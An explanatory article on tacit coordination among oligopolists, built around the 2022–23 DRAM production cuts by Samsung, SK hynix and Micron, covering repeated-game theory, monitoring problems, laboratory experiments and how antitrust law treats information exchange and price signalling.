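# Tacit coordination in concentrated technology markets and how competition authorities assess it

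## Parallel conduct and the three explanations for it

Tacit coordination occurs when rival firms, without any agreement, keep prices above, or output below, the competitive level because each expects the others to respond to what it does. Economists usually call it tacit collusion. It matters to competition law (antitrust law, in the United States) because it can cost buyers as much as a cartel would, even where the firms have broken no rule. It is also hard to recognise, because rivals often make similar moves at about the same time and many of those moves are innocent. Lawyers call such moves parallel conduct, whatever the cause.

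Memory chips are a well-documented example. Three companies make most of the world's DRAM (dynamic random access memory, the working memory of computers, phones and servers), and all three announced production cuts between October 2022 and April 2023. On 26 October, the South Korean firm SK hynix (2022) reported that operating profit had fallen by 60.5% in a quarter, and said it would cut the next year's investment by more than half and gradually reduce output of its less profitable products. On 16 November, its American rival Micron (2022) said it was cutting the number of silicon wafers it started to process by about 20% from the previous fiscal quarter. Samsung Electronics, the largest of the three, did not announce a cut until 7 April 2023, when it described the cut as "meaningful" but did not disclose its size. Neither Samsung officials nor analysts could recall an earlier announcement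 of the kind, Lee and Yang (2023) reported for Reuters. Until that month, Samsung had maintained that it would not seek an artificial cut, according to Asia News Network's *Samsung posts worst quarterly earnings in 14 years*.

### A shock, a forecast of rivals, or an agreement

A common shock is an event that gives all rivals the same reason to act, and the fall in demand for chips was clearly one. Phone and computer makers had stocked up on chips during the pandemic, so when shoppers cut back, these manufacturers used up their stocks and ordered less. SK hynix said that memory prices fell by 20% in the third quarter of 2022, according to a news report that Yole Group carried, and Lee and Yang put the fall at about 70% over the nine months to April 2023. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, called the imbalance between supply and demand the most severe in 13 years (Associated Press,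 2022). The slump also reached beyond the memory makers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes processors designed by other firms, trimmed its investment plan for 2022 too. A firm that is losing money on its chips has a reason to make fewer of them even if it doesn't consider its rivals.

Firms with only two or three serious rivals do think about them, though, so the second explanation is that each firm decides alone but takes into account what it expects the others to do. Samsung's managers could see that SK hynix and Micron had already cut production. Without talking to either rival, they could work out that a cut by the market leader would support prices more than either earlier cut, and that if Samsung kept its factories running at full capacity, the others might increase production again. On the morning of the announcement, Samsung's shares rose by 4.5% and SK hynix's by 5.6%, so investors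 evidently thought Samsung's cut was good for SK hynix. Samsung's rise may have been smaller because it also reported very poor profits that day. US courts call this kind of parallel conduct conscious parallelism, and it is lawful.

The third explanation is that the firms agreed that each would hold back if the others did. Nobody has proved such an agreement over these cuts, but buyers have alleged one. In November 2026 a US judge allowed their suit to proceed, taking the facts in the complaint as true for that purpose, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026). The judge also found that Samsung's lag of about four and a half months was not long enough to defeat an allegation of parallel conduct at that early stage.

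These explanations can apply at the same time or one after another. A slump may lead firms to make cuts that they then keep in place, each watching the others, after demand has recovered. An investigator who shows that the slump was real has therefore explained why the cuts began, but perhaps not why they lasted so long.

### Why the price chart looks the same

An oligopoly is a market with few sellers, and concentration is how much of the market the largest sellers hold. According to figures from the research firm TrendForce, reported in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), Samsung had 39.4% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix 24.9%, Micron 23.3% and the Chinese maker CXMT 9.5%. Competition authorities often summarise such figures with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage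 shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. DRAM scores about 2,800, which is between the scores for a market of three equal firms and a market of four.

Sellers in a market like this are interdependent, meaning that each one's profit depends on what the others do, and each of them knows it. A company with a quarter of the world's memory chip business has to take a rival's new factory into account, whereas a wheat farmer can ignore the harvest on the next farm.

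In textbooks, the competitive price equals marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. A supracompetitive price is any price above that level. This standard is rather strict for an oligopoly, because even firms that consider only the present quarter will hold back some output, knowing that extra units lower the price of everything they sell. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, therefore measure tacit coordination against the static Nash equilibrium, the outcome such short-sighted rivals would reach, where each firm does the best it can given what the others are doing now.

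It is hard to tell from the price alone whether firms are coordinating. Suppose the market price equals 100 minus total output, and three identical firms sell 10 units each, so total output is 30 and the price is 70. An outsider can see both numbers, but whether they reflect competition or coordination depends on marginal cost, which outsiders seldom know.

| Marginal cost | What a price of 70 means |
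|---|---|
| 70 | The textbook competitive price |
| 60 | The price that three short-sighted rivals reach separately: with 20 units coming from the other two, each earns most by selling 10 |
| 40 | The monopoly price: a single owner of all three firms would choose it |

If marginal cost is 40, the firms are restricting their output. Each earns 300, and any one of them could earn 400 by selling 20 units while the others kept their output unchanged. Each may refrain because it expects the others to retaliate, or because they all agreed to refrain. The price of 70 and every other number on the chart would be the same in both cases.

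The order of events is only weak evidence of why the firms cut output. In the same example, with a marginal cost of 60, a short-sighted firm expands when its rivals cut. If the other two reduce their combined output from 20 units to 14, its own best quantity rises from 10 to 13. On that logic, SK hynix and Micron left a gap in late 2022 that Samsung had reason to fill, so its decision to cut as well needs further explanation. Samsung may have taken a longer view of how its rivals would behave, or there may have been an agreement. Demand also kept weakening, which could explain the cut too. Samsung's operating profit for the first quarter of 2023 was 96% below that of a year earlier.

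The later part of the DRAM chart is also ambiguous. In November 2025 TrendForce (2025) forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise by 45–50% in one quarter. Its forecast for the first quarter of 2026, published by I-Connect007, was a further 90–95%. By September 2026 it expected the pace to slow to 13–18% a quarter. Demand from artificial intelligence surely explains part of the increase, since cloud companies accepted higher prices to secure supply. It is less clear why supply did not catch up sooner. Factories take years to build, and managers who had just been through record losses may have been cautious about building them, may have counted on their rivals' caution, or may have had an understanding with those rivals. Any of these would produce the same steep rise in prices. To choose between them, an economist needs evidence about costs, capacity and what each firm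 would have done alone, while a lawyer needs evidence about how the firms made their decisions.

### Collusion for economists and agreement for lawyers

That difference in the evidence arises because the two professions mean different things by collusion. Economists judge coordination by its outcome. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) defines tacit collusion as the ability of a group of oligopolists to coordinate, even without explicit agreement, so as to raise prices or profits at consumers' expense. This definition does not require fault. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road, each able to read the other's sign and change its own at once, might both settle at the monopoly price without discussing it, and an economist would call that collusion.

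Lawyers ask how the firms reached that outcome. The main US statute requires an agreement for a violation, so the two station owners have done nothing illegal if they only read each other's signs. If they telephoned each other first, they have probably committed a crime. Green and colleagues, who discuss the petrol stations, add that Canadian investigators found fuel retailers phoning one another to settle prices and the timing of increases. So firms may need to talk even in a market where silent coordination looks easy.

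To match the two vocabularies, Green and colleagues divide collusion into two stages. Firms must first set up the arrangement, by settling on a price, a division of the gains and a response to cheating, and then run it. Which term applies depends on whether the firms communicate, or pay one another, at each stage.

| Communication to set it up | Communication to run it | Economists' term | US lawyers' term |
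|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes | Explicit collusion | Explicit collusion |
| Yes | No | Explicit collusion | Tacit agreement |
| No | No | Tacit collusion | Tacit coordination |

What economists call tacit collusion is often lawful, but a tacit agreement in restraint of trade is not, and a reader who moves from an economics journal to a court ruling can easily confuse the two. Some economic models add to the confusion because they describe only how a scheme runs, and economists call the result tacit even though the firms would almost certainly have had to talk to set it up. Edward Green and Robert Porter acknowledged this about their influential 1984 model, for which they thought it natural to assume an explicit agreement at the start. Firms in an industry with a history of collusion, however, may be able to resume it without a new discussion.

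Green and colleagues offer their table as one interpretation, and the law is less clear-cut than the table. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar whom they quote, finds no sharp consensus on whether tacit agreements are enough for liability. Many authorities, including the Supreme Court, have said that they are, but the term is so ambiguous that Kaplow finds it hard to know what such statements mean. William Kovacic and colleagues, whom Green and colleagues also quote, call the line between tacit agreement and mere tacit coordination "indistinct" and note that courts have broad discretion over where to draw it.

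The usual defence of making so much depend on the indistinct line between agreement and tacit coordination is practical. A court can order firms to stop meeting, but it is much less clear how it could order a firm to set prices as if it had no rivals, or how the firm would obey. Critics reply that buyers pay the same price whether firms coordinate tacitly or by agreement, and that a rule about communication mostly catches firms that communicate clumsily. Both points seem right, which may be why most jurisdictions do not rely on a ban on agreements alone.

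### The legal instruments and who uses them

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids every "contract, combination... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, though courts apply this only to unreasonable restraints. The Department of Justice enforces it, with criminal charges for outright cartels, and the Federal Trade Commission can challenge similar conduct under its own statute. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs may seek three times their losses, as the appeals judge Lee (2026) noted in an opinion. Direct proof of an agreement is rare, so plaintiffs usually rely on plus factors, which are facts beyond parallel conduct that make an agreement a more likely explanation. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices, in which rivals have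 contact and knowingly substitute cooperation for the risks of competition. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold together (collective dominance). The European Commission and national authorities enforce both articles, and injured buyers can claim damages in national courts. Under merger control, an authority can oppose a proposed merger that would make coordination among the remaining firms easier (coordinated effects). Some authorities, including the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority, can also conduct market investigations, which examine a whole market and can lead to remedies even if no firm has broken the law. South Korea, Japan, China and other Asian countries have their own competition statutes and agencies.

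### Why technology markets raise the question so often

Several traits of technology markets make parallel conduct common and its cause hard to establish. The most obvious is the small number of suppliers in memory chips, graphics chips, app stores and cloud services, though this does not prove coordination. In *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007) studied the mergers in which the European Commission had feared coordinated effects and found that the Commission treated tacit collusion as rare and largely confined to markets with two firms of similar size. DRAM, by contrast, has three makers and a fourth growing fast, and the largest is well ahead of the others.

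Few firms make chips, largely because factories are so expensive. Samsung invested 53.1 trillion won in 2022, about $40 billion at the exchange rate of April 2023. Spending on that scale keeps newcomers out and makes supply slow to change in either direction. For example, one analyst expected SK hynix's investment cut to take around six months to affect output. Prices therefore swing widely even when every firm acts alone, and a price far above marginal cost in a good year may be only what a firm needs to pay for its factory over a whole cycle.

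Memory chips are standard products as well. Manufacturers build them to common industry specifications, so that, as the trade outlet PYMNTS explained, a computer or phone maker can replace one company's chip with a rival's and change nothing else. Rivals' prices for interchangeable goods move together under fierce competition, since no buyer will pay more for the same thing, and they move together under a cartel. (Cloud services and app stores are less uniform, and there the parallel conduct is more often in contract terms or commission rates.)

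Technology companies also disclose much about their plans to the public. Customers need product roadmaps to design their own devices, and investors expect quarterly updates on spending and output. When SK hynix announced its cuts, it said it would keep investment and production down for a certain period to bring supply and demand back into balance. Micron stated that DRAM supply in 2023 "will need to shrink", apparently meaning the industry's supply, not just its own, and Mehrotra told investors that the company was "exercising supply discipline". Shareholders had good reason to want this information during a slump, but Samsung, which had not yet cut production, could read it the same day.

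## How rivals can keep prices high without an agreement

Micron's managers could talk publicly about supply discipline and still run their factories at full capacity. Each firm has an incentive to expand output. In the earlier example with a marginal cost of 40, any one of the three firms could have earned a third more by expanding alone. If the firms competed only once, each would expand. But the same few chip makers compete every quarter, and economists use the theory of repeated games to work out when the prospect of retaliation is enough to stop a firm from expanding.

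### When cheating does not pay

The model uses three figures for a firm's profit in one period. The firm earns πC while all the firms coordinate. It earns πD if it deviates, by undercutting the coordinated price or exceeding its coordinated output, while the others carry on as before. It earns πN when all the firms compete as if the period were the last. The model also uses a discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit earned one period later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, δ for one year is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

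Suppose every firm follows a simple rule: coordinate as long as everyone has done so, and after any deviation compete for ever. A firm that keeps to the rule earns πC in every period. That stream is worth πC/(1 − δ) today, because 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − δ). A firm that deviates earns πD once and πN from then on. So coordination pays if

πC/(1 − δ) ≥ πD + δπN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

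δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN).

The top of the fraction is the one-period gain from cheating, and the bottom is how far the cheat's profit falls once the punishment starts. The firms don't need a contract because each acts in its own interest throughout. Even during the punishment, a firm can do no better than compete while the others are competing.

Price competition between identical products is the simplest case. If all the firms have the same constant unit cost, competition drives the price down to that cost, and πN is zero. When n firms coordinate, they share a total profit Π, so πC is Π/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market, so πD is very nearly Π. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so the threshold is 1/2 for two firms, 2/3 for three and 3/4 for four. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that an additional firm makes coordination harder because each firm then has a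 smaller share of the coordinated profit to lose and more business to take from its rivals.

Memory makers decide how much to produce long before they know the selling price, so an example in which firms choose output is closer to their situation. In this example, three firms have no costs, and the price equals 12 minus their total output.

| | Output of the firm | Output of each rival | Price | Profit of the firm |
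|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Coordination | 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Deviation | 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

A single owner of all three firms would produce 6 units, so under coordination each firm makes 2 and earns 12 per period. If one firm expects its rivals to make 4 units between them, the price it faces is 8 minus its own output, and it maximizes its profit at 16 by making 4. It gains 4 in that period but loses 3 in every later one, because each firm earns only 9 once coordination ends. Coordination can therefore be sustained if δ ≥ (16 − 12)/(16 − 9) = 4/7, or about 0.57. The same calculation gives a minimum δ of 9/17 (0.53) for two firms and 25/41 (0.61) for four.

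These thresholds rise more slowly than those for price competition, because a firm that raises its output also lowers the price of its own units. Retaliation is also weaker, since the cheating firm still earns 9 during the punishment rather than zero. Ivaldi and colleagues find no general answer to whether coordination is easier in prices or in output.

### Patience is rarely the obstacle

If rivals take T years to notice a deviation and respond, the cheating firm earns πD throughout, and δ^T replaces δ in the earlier condition. For three firms that compete on price, at 10% annual interest, coordination survives if (1/1.1)^T is at least 2/3, which allows a delay of up to about 4.25 years. In the output example, the limit is almost six years. At 20% interest, three price-setting firms could sustain coordination with a delay of up to 2.2 years.

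Few firms could undercut their rivals for very long without being noticed. A memory maker with spare capacity can respond within months, although one that has to build a factory first cannot. Some managers give less weight to future profits than a bank would, for instance if their company is close to bankruptcy or they expect to leave soon. But coordination requires more than patience. Otherwise, sellers in almost every three-firm market would charge the monopoly price, and many clearly don't.

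### Choosing one outcome among many

Part of the difficulty is that patient firms have too many options. Roughly, a family of results known as the folk theorem shows that if players are patient enough, almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than under punishment can be an equilibrium. With δ at 0.91, the three firms in the example can produce 2 units each. They can also produce 2.5 each and earn 11.25 each, or split the monopoly output into 1.6, 2 and 2.4 units and earn 9.6, 12 and 14.4 respectively. Competing for ever is also an equilibrium. An economist can therefore prove that coordination is possible in a market without learning whether it happens there, as Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge.

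Modest restraint is much easier to sustain than the full monopoly outcome. If each firm produces 2.5 units, the discount factor δ needs to be only 4/13, about 0.31, and the firms still earn three-quarters of the extra profit. But they have to settle on the same outcome, and they won't all prefer the same one. The firm with 1.6 units, for example, would rather have 2.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described one way people can coordinate without communicating. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had no way of arranging it. Many chose Grand Central Terminal at noon. The station's only advantage over many other places was that each person could expect the other to think of it. Such an outcome is called a focal point. In a market, it might be a round number, last year's price, or the firms' existing market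 shares.

Focal points are easiest to find when similar firms sell one standard product, like a memory chip. When products are less uniform, firms may not know what counts as restraint. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a firm that doesn't want to upset its competitors can still improve quality as long as it doesn't cut prices, and whether a Christmas promotion breaks the understanding. A cloud company with hundreds of prices and frequent new services would face the same problem.

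Firms can also settle on an outcome through price leadership, in which one firm raises its price and the others decide whether to follow. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models firms that all know their rivals will at least match a price increase, but do not all know who should lead or how high to go. Prices rise in this model, but not to the best price the firms could have sustained. The output example suggests why. A leader loses sales until the others follow, and the reward for leading shrinks as the price nears the monopoly level. Going from 5.5 to 6 raises joint profit only from 35.75 to 36, so no firm has much reason to go first. Announcing the increase publicly may make leading less risky.

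### Telling a cheat from a bad quarter

Once firms have found a common price or output, each has to know whether the others are keeping to it. Stigler (1964) made this problem central to the subject in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, which assumes that oligopolists want to collude and examines when they can police one another. Sellers can disguise a price cut to a business customer as a change in other terms of the sale, so a rival often finds out only by losing the customer. Even that does not prove that someone cut prices, because every firm loses some customers anyway.

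*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, because a fair die would produce at least 20 losses about one time in 12. At 40 losses in 100, the chance falls to about one in 50. At 400 in 1,000, bad luck is no longer a serious explanation, but firms can't always wait to gather that much evidence.

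In Stigler's analysis, secret discounts are harder to hide when more customers receive them. If rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, a firm that offers it to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being discovered, and with 1,000 customers discovery is almost certain. Stigler concluded that sellers would often keep prices high for small buyers while secretly cutting them for large ones.

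Stigler also calculated how much business a firm that secretly cuts prices could take before its rivals should suspect it, assuming they become suspicious when their losses exceed the normal level by one standard deviation. With three sellers and 20 customers, 90% of whom normally return to the same supplier, the firm can take from each rival extra sales equal to 14.8% of an average firm's total. With 400 customers, the figure falls to 2.8%. A small number of phone makers, server makers and cloud companies buy much of the world's memory, so by this reasoning secret discounts on memory chips should be tempting and hard to detect.

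Buyers can make it harder for sellers to check on one another by inventing offers from rivals, which Stigler thought they often did. Governments tend to make it easier, because a public authority that opens sealed bids in public and names each bidder gives colluding firms an ideal way to see what each of them bid.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that see the market price but not their rivals' output. Demand also varies randomly, so a firm cannot tell whether a low price comes from a rival producing more or from weak demand. In the model, the firms restrict output until the price drops below a trigger level, then compete for a fixed period before restricting output again.

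In Green and Porter's model, no firm ever cheats and every firm knows this, but price wars still break out when demand is weak enough to push the price below the trigger. The firms can't agree to overlook these falls, because a firm that expected no price war to follow would produce more and blame the lower price on weak demand. Green and Porter give the example of a hypothetical industry where the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week. A price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

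Ivaldi and colleagues set out a simpler version by the economist Jean Tirole, which shows how noise eats into the profits of coordination. Two firms charge the same price, and each sees only its own sales. In some quarters demand vanishes completely, so a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether its rival undercut it. The firms respond to a quarter without sales by starting a price war that is just long enough to make cheating unprofitable. At 10% annual interest, the model gives these results:

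| Chance that demand vanishes in a quarter | Shortest price war that deters cheating | Share of all quarters spent in price wars |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 quarters | 17% |
| 25% | 3 quarters | 43% |
| 40% | 6 quarters | 71% |

If demand vanishes half the time or more, no price war is long enough.

In Green and Porter's model, repeated price collapses sustain collusion. They saw a lesson for officials, who had sometimes taken such collapses as a sign that collusion kept failing and that they had no need to intervene. But an ordinary slump can produce a similar price pattern. The memory chip cuts of 2022 and 2023 also fit the model awkwardly, because its firms respond to a low price by expanding production, while the memory makers cut theirs. If their conduct was coordinated at all, the cuts look more like the end of a punishment than the start of one. The model also assumes a stable industry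 whose firms know one another's costs, which describes 1880s railways better than chip making.

### Capacity, costs and the business cycle

Economists have shown that many features of a market raise or lower the δ that coordination requires, and European judges drew on similar ideas for the merger test in their 2002 Airtours judgment. One of the more important features is how similar the firms are. Suppose buyers will pay up to 100 for each of 100 units, and one firm can make them at a cost of 40 each while its only rival's cost is 55. If they split the market equally at a price of 100, the low-cost firm earns 3,000. It could earn 6,000 by undercutting its rival, and it would still earn 1,500 in the price war that followed, because it could sell all 100 units at just under 55. It therefore needs a δ of at least 2/3 to keep coordinating, compared with 1/2 if the firms had equal costs. If the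 rival lets it have 57% of the market, the requirement falls to 0.57. But if the rival's cost is above 70, the low-cost firm would earn more from the price war than from half the market at the high price.

A firm whose factories are nearly full has little to gain by undercutting its rivals, but it also can't do much to punish a rival that undercuts. In a model that Ivaldi and colleagues take from Compte, Jenny and Rey, the smaller firms together cannot supply the whole market, and the δ required to keep prices high equals the largest firm's share of total capacity. If Samsung's 39% of DRAM revenue is a rough guide to its share of capacity, the required δ would be about 0.4, well below the 2/3 for three firms with unlimited capacity. Unequal capacity hinders coordination because a bigger leading firm can take more sales by undercutting and has less to fear from retaliation.

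This model applies only when the firms have more capacity than the market needs. In a severe shortage, each can sell everything it makes at a high price without any coordination, so the firms could only coordinate on building new factories. That is harder because firms build factories in large, infrequent steps, and rivals cannot reverse a factory once it is built. Ivaldi and colleagues describe work on a European paper merger in which the economist Kai-Uwe Kühn found no scope for coordination on capacity when demand is constant and capacity never wears out. Coordination becomes possible again when demand is growing and equipment is ageing, as is the case for memory makers, because firms must keep investing and can therefore retaliate.

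Firms are most tempted to cheat at the peak of the business cycle, when they can take the most business from rivals and the punishment will come when demand is lower. If demand alternates between 50% above and 50% below its average, two price-setting firms need a discount factor (δ) of about 0.63 to coordinate throughout the cycle, compared with 0.5 in a steady market. Coordination is easiest at the bottom of the cycle, so the slump of 2022 and 2023 favoured it. One would expect cheating in the boom of 2026 if memory makers had spare chips to sell.

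### Innovation, buyers and contact across markets

Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that coordination is less of a worry in markets driven by innovation, since a firm that may soon lose its position has less future profit to protect. In their model, the yearly chance of being wiped out reduces the value of future profits, just as interest does. For three price-setting firms at 10% interest, that chance would have to exceed about 27% a year before coordination failed, and few markets are that turbulent. Innovation is a much weaker obstacle when the same few companies make each new generation of a product, as is mostly the case with memory chips. Easy entry also makes coordination harder, because newcomers will erode the incumbents' profits whether or not they cooperate. In markets where people want to use whatever others use, such as app stores, undercutting is even more attractive because an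 early lead may become permanent.

Large buyers can defend themselves to some extent. The US government used to buy vaccines in bulk to undermine collusion, because each order was then worth more and the next was further off. However, order size alone undermines coordination only when it is extreme. If three sellers face a 10% interest rate and would detect any undercutting, undercutting to win a single order pays only if that order yields more profit than the whole market ordinarily earns in five years. Large orders probably damage coordination more when their terms are secret because, as Stigler argued, secret price cuts are harder for rivals to detect.

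Technology companies also tend to compete with each other in more than one market. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, for example, all make both DRAM and flash storage chips. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) examines when this helps firms coordinate. It makes no difference if the firms and markets are identical and costs are constant, because a firm that cheats will cheat in every market at once, so the gain and the punishment grow in proportion. Contact helps when the markets differ, because if the threatened punishment in one market is more than enough to deter cheating there, the excess can help deter cheating in another.

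In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, two firms have one market to themselves and share a second with a third firm. If the markets are separate, coordination requires a discount factor δ of at least 1/2 in the first and 2/3 in the second. With a δ of 0.62, the third firm will cooperate if it gets 38% of the second market. The other two will accept 31% each there because cheating would also cost them their profits in the first. Linking the markets this way allows coordination in both as long as δ is at least 3/5.

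There is some evidence of tacit coordination among airlines. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, a study of US carriers, found that those that met on few routes did not cooperate on fares, while those that met on many achieved almost perfect coordination. Additional contact made a difference only between carriers that did not already have a lot of it. Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, showed that firms can also sustain high prices by staying out of one another's territories, so a lack of contact between obvious rivals does not necessarily rule out coordination.

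### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments can test whether coordination that is possible in theory happens in practice, because the experimenter sets the costs and controls whether anyone talks. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports experiments in which groups of two to five people played firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce. Pairs sometimes restricted output. Groups of three produced roughly what short-sighted competitors would, and groups of four or five never colluded.

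Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods to test the objection that players had too little time to learn. Pairs slowly became collusive, but no four-firm market did so permanently, and average output in four-firm markets stayed above the competitive benchmark. The objection that students are not executives is slightly stronger. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites an experiment by Waichman and colleagues in which two-firm markets colluded more often than three-firm markets, but the difference was not significant when the players were managers.

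In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) ran a pricing experiment with and without communication. They assigned 168 students to markets of two, four, six or eight firms. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100, had no costs, and could supply all 300 simulated customers. The firm with the lowest price served the whole market, and firms tied for the lowest price shared it. The players could not communicate for the first 29 rounds. In the next 24, they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting each price. From the 21st round of each phase, the players understood that there was a 5/6 chance of another round, which serves as the discount factor.

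| Firms | δ required in theory | Average price without talk | Average price with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

In the four-firm row, δ was 0.83, high enough in theory for the players to sustain a price of 100, yet they averaged only 6 without talking. When they could talk for one minute a round, the average rose to 81, although talking changed neither the payoffs nor the available punishments. This is good evidence that the players' difficulty was finding and trusting a common plan, and had little to do with patience. Groups of eight firms also raised prices substantially by talking, even though the simple theory rules out coordination among them.

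Communication raised the average price most in groups of four, by 75 points, compared with 43 in pairs and 54 in groups of eight. Pairs could do fairly well without communicating. This may explain why detected cartels are not concentrated in the markets with the fewest sellers. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) point out in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* that firms have less reason to form a cartel where tacit coordination is already profitable.

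The content of communication also affects prices. In experiments by Andres, communication raised prices only when it was very explicit about how the cartel planned to behave, and the effect disappeared when someone expressly distanced themselves from the plan. Freitag, Roux and Thöni found in *Communication and Market Sharing* (2020) that exchanging hard information raised prices only slightly, while exchanging soft information, which the recipient cannot verify, raised them substantially.

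Fonseca and Normann rightly warn against reading their numbers literally. Their players met for about an hour and could take the entire market by undercutting one another by a single unit. Managers of chip companies have years of experience with the same rivals, public statements to study, and factories that limit how much they can gain by undercutting. Companies also increasingly leave pricing decisions to software, and even simple algorithms can push prices up, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). DRAM has three large makers and a smaller fourth, which is in the range where silent coordination was difficult in the laboratory, but the experiments can't establish that it is difficult for actual chip makers such as Samsung.

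Fonseca and Normann also let some groups of four talk in the first phase and then cut off communication. These groups' prices averaged 89 while they could talk and 67 afterwards, although the later prices drifted down with time. Groups that had never talked averaged 6. Other groups played both phases without talking and did no better in the second, so practice alone does not explain the difference. Firms that once had an explicit understanding may therefore keep prices high long after their last conversation. An investigator who looks for contacts only during the period of high prices could miss the ones that mattered. A court that measures a cartel's harm against prices charged just after it ended may set the damages too low.

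## Public announcements and exchanges of information between rivals

The players in Fonseca and Normann's experiment raised prices sharply by typing messages to one another. Executives who had the same conversation in the United States would risk prison. In *Collusion in Plain Sight*, Harrington considers a firm that has decided competition is too intense and needs its rivals to understand that they should all compete less. A secret meeting is the most effective way to do that, but prosecution is almost certain if evidence of the meeting comes out. An announcement to customers or shareholders is safer because the firm has a legitimate reason to address them, and its rivals can listen. But the rivals can't ask what the firm meant, and they can accept only through what they do or announce next.

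### What rivals can do with each kind of information

Information about the future mainly helps firms choose a common course. If one firm in the earlier three-firm output example announces that it will make 2 units next quarter, its rivals no longer have to guess which outcome it has in mind, but they still have to decide whether to believe it. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and commits nobody.

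Information about the past mainly helps firms check on one another. Suppose the price in the same example falls from 6 to 4. One firm may have doubled its output, raising the total from 6 units to 8, or demand may have weakened, so that the price is now 10 minus total output instead of 12 minus total output. Firms that see only the price can't tell which happened, and in Green and Porter's model they would start a price war either way. If a trade association then publishes total output, firms can infer that demand weakened if the total is still 6 units, or that a firm cheated if it is 8.

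Aggregated figures can therefore be harmful. With two firms, each can subtract its own output from the total and learn exactly what the other produced. With three, the total doesn't identify the cheat, but the firms can still retaliate by all competing again. With 50, one firm's extra output would be hard to notice. Figures for individual firms are more dangerous because they allow retaliation against the cheat alone, and figures for individual customers can expose the secret discounts that Stigler thought were hard to police.

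Sales reports that nobody can verify may still help rivals collude. *On Communication and Collusion* (Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna, 2016) models firms that see only their own sales and then tell each other how much they sold. When the firms charge the same price, their sales tend to rise and fall together. A firm that secretly undercuts the others can no longer guess their sales, so it can't invent a figure that will match.

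Buyers can use published information too, for instance to find a cheaper seller, whereas private exchanges between rivals rarely benefit them. But in a concentrated market, publication can also lead to higher prices. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began to publish the prices that ready-mixed concrete makers actually charged, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year, and Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard (1997) concluded that the published figures had probably helped the sellers coordinate.

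### Trade associations and market research firms

Firms often exchange past data through a trade association or a research company. US antitrust law can apply to such an exchange even if the firms never agree on a price, because the exchange itself can be the agreement. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court considered exchanges among 18 makers of cardboard boxes, which together shipped about 90% of those made in the south-eastern United States. When one maker asked another what it had last charged a particular customer, the other usually answered, expecting the same favour in return. A maker that knew its rival's price usually matched it. The Court held that the exchange had stabilised prices and was unlawful.

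That decision did not make every exchange illegal. In 1925 the Court had allowed flooring makers to share average costs and details of past sales that did not identify customers, and in 1978 it said that exchanging price data is not automatically unlawful. Judges consider how concentrated the market is and how recent, detailed and public the data are. For years, many companies relied on a safety zone that the US agencies had written for healthcare. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old and come from at least five providers, none of them accounting for more than 25% of any statistic. Three dominant chip makers could not have met the five-provider condition on their own. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023.

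The same year, the Department of Justice sued the data company Agri Stats, alleging that it gave meat processors detailed reports on one another's prices, costs and output while denying those reports to buyers. Association meetings can matter more than any report because they give rivals a reason to meet in person. Buyers of inductors (a small electronic component) alleged that association meetings gave the manufacturers such a reason.

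### Advance notice of price increases

A price leader that announces an increase several weeks ahead, and can cancel it, can find out whether its rivals will follow before it loses any customers.

Around 1990, US airlines could signal their pricing plans to each other with unusual precision through the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which they owned jointly and which distributed their fares to every airline and to travel agents' computers. An airline could file a fare increase with a future starting date, wait to see whether its rivals filed the same one, and postpone, change or withdraw it if they did not. It could also use codes to link fares on different routes. According to the Department of Justice, this allowed an airline to offer, in effect, to end a discount on a route important to a rival if the rival ended one on a route important to the airline.

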